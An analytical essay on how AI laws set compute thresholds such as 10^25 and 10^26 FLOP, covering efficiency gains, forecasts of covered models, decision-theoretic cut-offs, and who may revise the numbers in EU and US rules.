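Many companies adapt models that someone else trained, so the law must specify when they take on a developer's duties. The Commission treats a company as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too.

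The EU's one-third criterion is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed number would treat the same kind of modification differently depending on the model's size. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier bill used a fixed number, covering fine-tuned versions of large models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27.

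A company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to meet the EU criterion, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

If a company modifying a model doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A modification of Llama 3.1 405B that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be too small to meet the criterion, but it would have met it if nobody outside Meta could estimate the model's compute.

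Coverage can also depend on who does the training. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The Commission treats this as further development of the same model, so the total is 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does the same additional training, it doesn't become a provider under the one-third criterion, because the addition is only 30% of the original compute. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, but the company couldn't use a numerical threshold to predict that.

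## How fast does a fixed threshold go out of date?

Even if every developer counted compute the same way, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become more outdated each year. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a threshold meant to identify dangerous models should fall over time. But if it is meant to identify only the most advanced models, it should rise, because developers keep buying more chips.

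*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post written after California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, describes a dilemma for legislators. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more of the industry, so they have to raise it to spare small firms. But raising it exempts smaller models that can do what only the largest could a few years earlier.

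### The same ability for less compute

If methods improve at a steady rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls like this:

C_t = C_0 / g^t

An ability that took C_0 FLOP at the start takes about C_0/g^t after t years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. With g = 3, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. With g = 6, it takes about 5 × 10^22, which is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

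The value of g is uncertain. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated it from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law that also accounted for the date, and found that the compute needed to predict standard texts equally well had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a gain of roughly three times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

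Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate was higher, at a factor of about six per year, but its range ran from one (no progress) to 50.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, estimated that once a model has shown an ability, the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This "catch-up" progress should be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers know the result is possible and can copy whatever the leader published.

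| Yearly gain | Estimate | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 | Time until a danger line is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Ho and colleagues, low end | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.9 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, central | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 | Ho and colleagues, high end | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 17 months |
| 6 | Epoch AI, central | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 15 months |
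| 16 | Scher, low end | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 10 months |
| 60 | Scher, high end | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 7 months |

The last row can't be right over three years. A single H100 chip running at half its top speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 26 hours, and nobody is known to have trained a GPT-4-class model on one chip in a day. The highest rates may describe the first year or so after a breakthrough, when many easy savings remain.

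Comparing individual models doesn't give a precise rate either. Hyperdimensional points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with eight billion parameters matched the original on key benchmarks. If such a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's Llama 3 8B was, it used about 29 times less compute than the estimate for GPT-4, a 9.5-fold gain in compute efficiency per year. But the GPT-4 estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the gain could be anywhere from twofold to 44-fold per year. Small models also tend to look better on popular benchmarks than they do elsewhere.

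A pair of models with published figures is more informative. Kimi K2, from July 2025, used 13 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, and is generally the stronger model. That looks like an efficiency gain of at least 13 times in one year. However, Meta may not have used the most efficient methods available in 2024, in which case a year of progress explains only part of the gap.

Even by the lower estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly compared with the pace of legislation. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and the Commission could first impose fines in August 2026. In those 32 months, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 19 if it fell threefold each year, or about 119 if it fell sixfold.

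These rates all describe broad abilities, such as predicting text or answering benchmark questions. Nobody appears to have measured how fast the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability is falling. It could fall more slowly if the ability depends on scarce data that better methods can't replace, or faster if developers put most of their effort into a related skill. Programming is a likely example of such a skill, because improvements that help a model write software may also help it attack software.

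### More models above the line

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning made the most detailed public forecast of the opposite drift. They first estimated how fast the total compute available for AI would grow. An analysis of chip production and data-centre construction suggested growth by a factor of 3.4 a year, while training runs from 2017 to 2023 suggested a factor of 6.3. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they acknowledge was subjective, which produced a weighted average of 4.1.

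They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running finished models. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

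| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models each year | 14 to 16 models | 6 to 35 |

The number of new models above each fixed threshold grows every year. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and at least three are known or estimated to have passed 10^26. To reach the median forecasts, developers would have to add an average of about 38 models a year above the lower threshold and 22 above the higher one. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months, which is roughly the pace needed for the lower threshold. But Epoch AI's list includes no models from 2026, so it can't yet be used to confirm the forecast for that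 year.

The forecast could be too low or too high. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which leaves out many obscure ones, so they expect their medians to be somewhat low. But they also note that the rules themselves might discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold.

If the EU raised its threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, more models would probably exceed it by the end of 2028 than exceeded the old threshold in mid-2025. Even the low end of the forecast for 10^26 is 45 models, compared with 33 above 10^25 in mid-2025.

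The relative threshold in the last row of the table avoids this growth. Suppose the largest run uses 20% of a year's training compute, and that it and all the models within a factor of ten of it together use 90%. If the other models are a third of its size on average, they use about 6.7% each, so there are ten or eleven of them. This count doesn't depend on the total compute, so it would stay the same if every company doubled its budget and all the runs grew together.

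A relative threshold would already have risen about tenfold. In 2023 the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. By the time xAI had trained Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25, and GPT-4 would no longer have been covered. Dropping GPT-4 makes sense if the purpose is to mark the frontier, but in 2025 it could still do everything it could do in 2023. Companies would also find it hard to plan, since whether a model was covered would depend on the size of a competitor's secret training run.

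The correct threshold for identifying dangerous models soon diverges from the correct threshold for identifying frontier models. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was correct for both purposes in 2023. If efficiency triples each year and the largest runs grow fourfold, by 2026 that threshold is 27 times too high for identifying dangerous models and 64 times too low for identifying frontier models. The correct values would be about 3.7 × 10^23 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which differ by a factor of around 1,700.

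### Changes that a yearly rate can't capture

If efficiency improved steadily, legislators could write the rate into the law and cut the threshold by, say, two-thirds every year. This assumes that a single curve relates training compute to capability, and that better methods only shift it toward less compute. Reinforcement learning, distillation and compute used when running a model all change the curve's shape.

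Reinforcement learning can suddenly improve a model's capabilities with little extra training compute. OpenAI's o1-high scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o on the science test GPQA Diamond with probably less than 10% more training compute, though it also spent longer on each answer. At the usual rate of about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that gain would take about 260 times as much, or the equivalent of five years of progress at a factor of three a year. A threshold lowered by two-thirds each year would have fallen far too slowly to keep up with that release. According to Hyperdimensional, the first versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably both have escaped Senate Bill 1047, which legislators had written to cover the next generation of frontier models.

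Because of distillation, the same ability can require very different amounts of compute in the same year. A follower who trains a small model on the outputs of the first model to reach that ability needs only a fraction of the compute the first developer used. This depends on a stronger model being available to learn from, which the follower's own compute doesn't reflect. A threshold low enough to cover the follower would also cover every ordinary model of the same size, most of them far less capable. Distillation can also happen without the first developer's consent. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that developers should have to monitor for unauthorised distillation of their models.

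Compute spent at use is the hardest of the three to fit into a training threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes three forms of it: generating many answers, reasoning for longer, and combining the output of several runs. The simplest to work out is generating many answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

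1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts 99% of the time. So a model with the same training compute can fail almost every time or succeed almost every time, depending on how many attempts its user runs. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can use more compute when answering. The example is hypothetical and nobody has measured such a case, but a reduction of that size would take a model from ten times the EU threshold to a tenth of it.

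Using more compute each time a model runs is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but a single attacker can do it cheaply. Kimi K2 performs about 6.4 × 10^10 operations for each token it generates (two for each of the 32 billion parameters it uses). Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about two millionths of the compute Moonshot AI used to train it. One H100 could do this in less than four hours at half its top speed, or in about a day and a half at 5%.

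Repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked. Someone attacking a computer system can run each program to see whether it works, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to test a single suggestion. Using more compute when running a model therefore weakens a training threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code of practice, and found that none of them attaches any duty to the compute used to run a model after training. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add separate rules for deployed models. Tools create a similar problem, because a modest model can do much more when connected to a web browser, a memory and a program that makes it keep trying.

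### The EU's review of 10^25

As of April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September. Bertuzzi calls the issue an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market without becoming unpredictable for companies.

The EU's threshold mainly serves to identify frontier models, so growth in budgets matters more. That favours a higher threshold, such as the 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommended.

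But a tenfold increase would also exclude some models that matter. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as a possible serious biological risk, may have used less than 10^26 FLOP, in which case the Commission would have to designate it individually. If the Commission keeps the current threshold, it will have more and more notifications to read, many about models far from the frontier.

### The dispute over 10^25 in Washington

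In the United States, the argument is about whether to adopt 10^25 at all. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. It later turned the proposals into a draft bill, which its representatives took to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported the effort in October, citing Politico. The draft would let a federal judge block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

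David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's 10^25 FLOP threshold almost at once. In a post on 17 October, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

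His figure for the frontier is plausible, but no developer has confirmed a run of that size. The gap is a factor of 50 when measured against Grok 4, the largest known run.

Whether the bill would reach small companies depends much more on the revenue and spending tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these tests as part of the June framework but doesn't say whether the draft repeats them. If the draft omits them, Sacks has a strong case, because Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs only about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

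If the draft includes the tests, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget is exempt however much compute it uses. The compute threshold then adds little, because almost any company that earns $500 million from AI could pay for a training run that crosses it. Sacks could still be right in the long term, because Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will pass it as the industry expands.

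The disagreement is also about what the threshold is for. Sacks judges it by whether it identifies frontier models, and by that standard it is badly out of date. Anthropic says in its framework that it based the criteria on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", so 10^25 is meant to identify models that could be dangerous. It adds that the compute needed to train such models may fall, and that a capability-based threshold might then make more sense. A threshold meant to identify dangerous models isn't too low merely because the leading companies have moved far above it. But Anthropic gives no calculation to show that danger begins near 10^25, and its spokesperson told Reuters that the bill was about "the most powerful models", which usually means frontier models.

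Anthropic has defended the bill on other points. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino agreed the draft could be improved, promised to revise the part that overrides state laws, and explained the aim of the power to block models. He also called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language, which suggests Anthropic meant the revenue and spending tests to apply.

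The same bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). All three use 10^26, so a federal threshold of 10^25 would be a tenth of the ones it replaced. A competing federal draft, the Great American AI Act, keeps the states' 10^26 and adds a revenue threshold (FPF, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

A low starting point would matter less if officials could easily change it. Anthropic proposed in its framework that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. But thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent" in the draft bill. Hashim also objects that only Congress could strengthen the rules once the bill had displaced state laws. If those rules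 include the compute line and Congress left it unchanged for five years, the line would be about 240 times too high to identify dangerous models, at the slower central estimate of efficiency growth. It would also be about 1,000 times too low to identify frontier models if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year.

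## How can a rule allow for a wrong threshold?

A threshold that goes out of date this quickly will be wrong for much of the time it is in force, whichever number legislators choose. The harm this does depends on how the rule treats the models it misclassifies. A threshold that is ten times too low does little harm if developers only have to send a letter, but a lot if they have to delay a release.

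### When is a model worth covering?

A simple rule from decision theory weighs the two kinds of error against each other. Let p be the probability that a model needs oversight, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Covering the model wastes F if it turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost of covering it is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of leaving it out is p × M. Covering it is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to:

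p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 1/21, or about 5%, chance of harm. A regulator should therefore cover a model even if it is 90% likely to be harmless. Most models just above such a threshold will be false alarms, but that alone doesn't mean the threshold is too low.

The regulator doesn't need to know p precisely. If some experts put it at zero and others at 12%, and the regulator finds both groups equally credible, the average is 6%, which is enough to cover the model.

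M includes only the harm that oversight would prevent. If the duties would prevent only half of the harm, M halves and the cut-off rises to about 9%. A duty that prevents nothing isn't worth imposing on any model. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation raises this concern about California's requirement that large developers file quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed.

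### Heavier duties, higher thresholds

To turn the cut-off into a number of FLOP, a regulator also has to know how p rises with compute, and nobody does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is as likely as not to need oversight. Suppose also that the odds (the chance that a model needs oversight divided by the chance that it doesn't) rise in proportion to compute. Covering a model is worthwhile when the odds exceed F / M, so:

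best threshold = 10^26 × F / M

The costs in the table are invented too.

| Duty | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Cut-off for p | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% | 10^24 FLOP |
| Yearly tests and audits | $5 million | $100 million | 5% | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Delay the release | $100 million | $200 million | 33% | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

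Notification prevents the least harm in this example but has the lowest threshold, because it imposes so little burden. A single threshold for all three duties would be too high for notification or too low for a delayed release.

The more weakly compute predicts danger, the further apart the thresholds for notifying and delaying should be, and the stronger the case for having separate thresholds. If the odds of danger rose with the square of compute, the thresholds would be 10^25 and about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of seven apart instead of 50.

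The EU has two compute thresholds, with documentation duties starting at around 10^23 FLOP and testing duties at 10^25. The US state laws start all their duties at 10^26 FLOP and use revenue to decide which companies have the heavier ones.

False alarms also take up the regulator's time. If its staff can examine 20 models a year, examining a harmless one may keep them from examining a dangerous one. This is a large part of why Erben and colleagues want a threshold that picks out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

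### Correcting mistakes one model at a time

The EU AI Act lets developers challenge their classification if the threshold wrongly covers their model, and it lets the Commission designate models below the threshold that it wrongly misses.

These procedures affect where the threshold should be. Suppose again that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If successful challenges removed 90% of the harm from false alarms, the cut-off for p would fall from 5% to 0.5%, which justifies a lower threshold. If the Commission could find and designate half of the dangerous models below the threshold in time, the cut-off would rise to 9%, which justifies a higher one. Erben and colleagues make the second argument when they recommend 10^26. They write that the threshold doesn't need to be perfect because the Commission can still designate models that fall below it.

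Both procedures are weaker in practice. Erben and colleagues think a developer should notify the Commission when it commits resources to the main training run, between a few days and two weeks before the run starts. No model exists to test at that point, so a developer challenging the classification can do little more than compare its design with existing models.

Designation is even harder, because a developer only has reason to argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. The Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a risky model, but the panel needs a way to find such models. It could start by investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, a check that Erben and colleagues suggest for catching false reports. That search would also find models that honest developers trained with unusually efficient methods, which are the models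 a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

### A cheap filter, then tests

Heim and Koessler propose using compute to filter models, then capability tests to choose the safeguards. Their proposal allows some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, to start before the tests are finished. Regulators should be able to lift those precautions later if they prove unnecessary.

Suppose ten of 100 models need oversight. A compute threshold flags nine of those ten and 30 of the other 90. Tests on the 39 flagged models then correctly identify eight of the nine that need oversight and wrongly identify three of the 30 that don't. The tests cut false alarms from 30 to three but raise misses from one to two.

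If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the errors cost 50F with the threshold alone (30 false alarms and one miss) and 43F with the tests added. The tests save only 7F, so they aren't worthwhile if each of the 39 costs more than about 0.18F. The tests would have saved 27F if they had caught all nine dangerous models. Because overlooking one dangerous model costs as much as 20 false alarms, developers, who have a reason to want low scores, shouldn't be the only ones who run the tests.

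The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, follows the same order. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. It couldn't release the model until it complied, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. This is a much heavier burden than Heim and Koessler had in mind for a first filter, because the developer of a harmless model could lose weeks of sales.

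President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, drops the compute filter and defines a "covered frontier model" as one that passes a threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Such a test could catch a small, efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. But it would miss a model that was useless for hacking but dangerous in biology, and a developer can't calculate the result before training.

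### Adding revenue, or regulating the company

The three state laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue test of $500 million a year. California's version is meant to cover the largest developers and riskiest models without burdening smaller companies, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Revenue affects the cost of a false alarm much more than it affects the probability of danger. An audit that costs $5 million is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. That is a good reason to spare small companies expensive duties but not cheap ones, because a dangerous model does just as much harm when its developer has little revenue. The states get this roughly right, since they still require small developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

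The weakness is that duties jump suddenly at each threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 FLOP, or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Illinois makes the second harder by counting the revenue of affiliated companies, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. But the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, as Mondaq explains, so a company whose sales grew from $100 million to $2 billion in a year would have only the lighter duties throughout that year.

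Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), arguing that the law should regulate the company instead of the model. The trigger could be its annual spending on AI research, and the duties would cover how it manages risk across everything it builds. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a rule would cover.)

This avoids most of the problems with counting compute. Nobody would have to decide whether synthetic data counts, or whether a modified model is a new one. A company that moved its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning would stay covered. The duties could also address dangers that aren't specific to one model, such as poor security or risky internal use of unreleased systems.

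A company-based rule misses a small company that builds something dangerous. If the trigger were $1 billion a year in research spending, a company with a $200 million budget would be exempt, although it could afford the roughly $70 million needed to rent chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run. The rule would also cover large companies whose research is harmless, unless it included a test of what they build.

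Illinois comes close to this design. From 2028, its yearly audits will examine the company, checking whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. But the developer must still have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so compute remains part of the trigger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that policymakers have seriously considered few of the possible measures, and mentions properties of organisations among the neglected ones. Which companies a law should cover can remain unsettled even after it passes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists this among the choices California faces as it implements its law.

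### Thresholds that move by themselves

Erben and colleagues suggest a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest known training run. No government appears to have put such a formula into AI law.

Erben and colleagues also point out that developers could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which covers GPT-4.5 if the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for its training is right. If another company announced a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would double and no longer cover GPT-4.5. If that company kept the run secret, its smaller competitors would stay covered.

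Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the long-term growth of training runs, which would make it depend less on any one announcement. The regulator could then publish a schedule that developers could plan for. If runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 this year would become 2 × 10^26 next year. But a rising schedule would suit only a threshold meant to track the frontier.

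AI companies have used another moving trigger in their own safety policies, based on how much effective compute has increased. In 2023, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling, and Anthropic's at every fourfold increase. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, so these figures may not reflect their current commitments.

The advantage is that nobody has to know where danger begins. Each test shows whether the last model was safe, and the multiple limits how much effective compute can grow before another test. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A developer's effective compute would then double in a little over three months and quadruple in less than seven.

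Effective compute is hard to measure. A developer could discover a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1-high only by testing the model, so it would have to run the test to find out whether the test was due. Testing on a fixed schedule, every three or six months, is a useful backstop. Using effective compute to trigger tests also suits a company that already tests its models better than a law, which has to specify who must start testing.

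### Who can change the number

Under all of these designs, the number or the test still needs to be revised from time to time. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a legal definition that changes over time. Legislators have given very different people the power to make such changes.

| Rule | Who decides | What a change requires |
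|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if they extend the period |
| California | State legislature | A new law, informed by yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Congress | A proposal from the Energy Secretary, then a joint resolution |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Director of the National Security Agency | A decision after consulting other officials, with no public notice |

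An earlier version of California's bill offered a faster method by giving the attorney general rulemaking authority, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the final version replaced this authority with recommendations. The Department of Technology can recommend changing the 10^26 threshold every year, but the legislature can ignore the recommendation.

The Senate bill would be slower still, because a joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026 and none had reached the floor by mid-September. If a change takes two years and efficiency triples each year, a danger line that is already too high will be too high by a further factor of nine when Congress fixes it. With a six-month procedure, that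 further factor is 1.7.

A quick procedure doesn't guarantee a quick change. The Commission has been able to change the threshold since the Act came into force in August 2024, but two years later it was still 10^25.

The director of the National Security Agency can act fastest, but with less public scrutiny. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and seems to leave the definition to the classified process. The White House finished the framework for applying the order by its August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House didn't publish the framework and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

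Outsiders can't tell how many models the framework is meant to cover. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report that the vetting would be limited to top-tier American products. Weeks later, a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that no one has to publish the results of a review or say whether a company took part. So nobody outside the government and the companies can count this threshold's misses and false alarms.

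The government can publish the threshold and still keep the test questions secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, which for decades used public figures such as the length of encryption keys while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She proposes that developers learn from a public measure of compute or capability whether they face a review, and that classified tests follow. Her proposal matches Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, except that the second stage is secret.

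### Speed, certainty and lobbying

Developers need some notice before a threshold changes. According to Erben and colleagues, developers plan their infrastructure three to 12 months before training begins, and training typically takes two to six months. A company could therefore be 18 months into a project when a lower threshold covers the model.

Advance notice matters much less when a threshold rises, because a higher threshold only removes duties. A regulator could raise a threshold immediately but announce a reduction a year ahead, and individually designate any dangerous model that appears in the meantime. Erben and colleagues suggest several measures of this kind, including published projections of future thresholds, minimum periods between changes and an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

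The paper's summary recommends reviewing the threshold twice a year, but its main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Such a body would notice new methods sooner and build up expertise. But companies would find continuous assessment harder to predict, and they could time their disclosures to influence it. Developers could also take advantage of fixed reviews by scheduling a training run just before or after one.

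Every review is also an opportunity to lobby. Anthropic and David Sacks have already argued over the 10^25 threshold in a bill that Congress hasn't passed, and an agency that reviewed its threshold twice a year would hear such arguments each time. Leaving the decision to a legislature doesn't prevent this, because companies lobby legislators too, and a legislature is less likely to publish the evidence for its choice.

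The best compromise is probably to make the procedure for changing a threshold depend on what the threshold triggers. An agency should be able to move a threshold for notification or testing, as the Commission can, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. The case for requiring a vote by elected politicians is much stronger if crossing the threshold can lead to a ban on release and fines of $1 million a day. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses one threshold for both testing and penalties, so its testing programme would be as hard to update as its penalties.

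### A procedure for choosing

Legislators should first state what the threshold is for. "Find the 20 most capable models on the market" and "find models with more than a 5% chance of needing oversight" are both usable purposes, but if a law mixes them, a later reviewer can't tell whether the threshold is wrong.

The next step is to settle on the measure before looking at which past models each option would cover. For compute, this includes deciding how to treat post-training, synthetic data and merged models. There should be a causal reason to expect the measure to serve the stated purpose.

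The regulator should then publish every measure and number it considered, and the models each would have covered. Bommasani argues that broad discussion among scientists could uncover new options, such as a threshold based jointly on compute and test results. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which expresses uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and publishes dissenting comments when its authors can't agree. He also acknowledges the criticism that seeking agreement in this way can push extreme possibilities into the background. This would be a serious fault for AI thresholds, because the case for a low cut-off depends on rare misses that do great harm.

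A review date is only useful if missing it has a consequence. The Senate bill's programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a decision but could also leave no oversight. A safer default for a frontier threshold would be to raise it at a published rate unless the regulator decides otherwise.

The last step is to name the evidence that would force a change, which the cost rule makes possible. If the cut-off is 5%, about one in 20 models close to the threshold should need oversight. Suppose the regulator tests 59 unrelated models just above the threshold and none needs oversight. If the true rate were 5%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the threshold is probably too low. Far fewer tests could show that the threshold is too high. If three of ten unrelated models just below it needed oversight, it almost certainly would be, since a true rate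 of 5% would produce three or more only about 1% of the time.

Few regulators will have 59 unrelated models near one threshold, so they will rarely have strong statistical grounds for raising it. They could have grounds for lowering it after ten tests, but only if the law lets them test models it doesn't otherwise cover.
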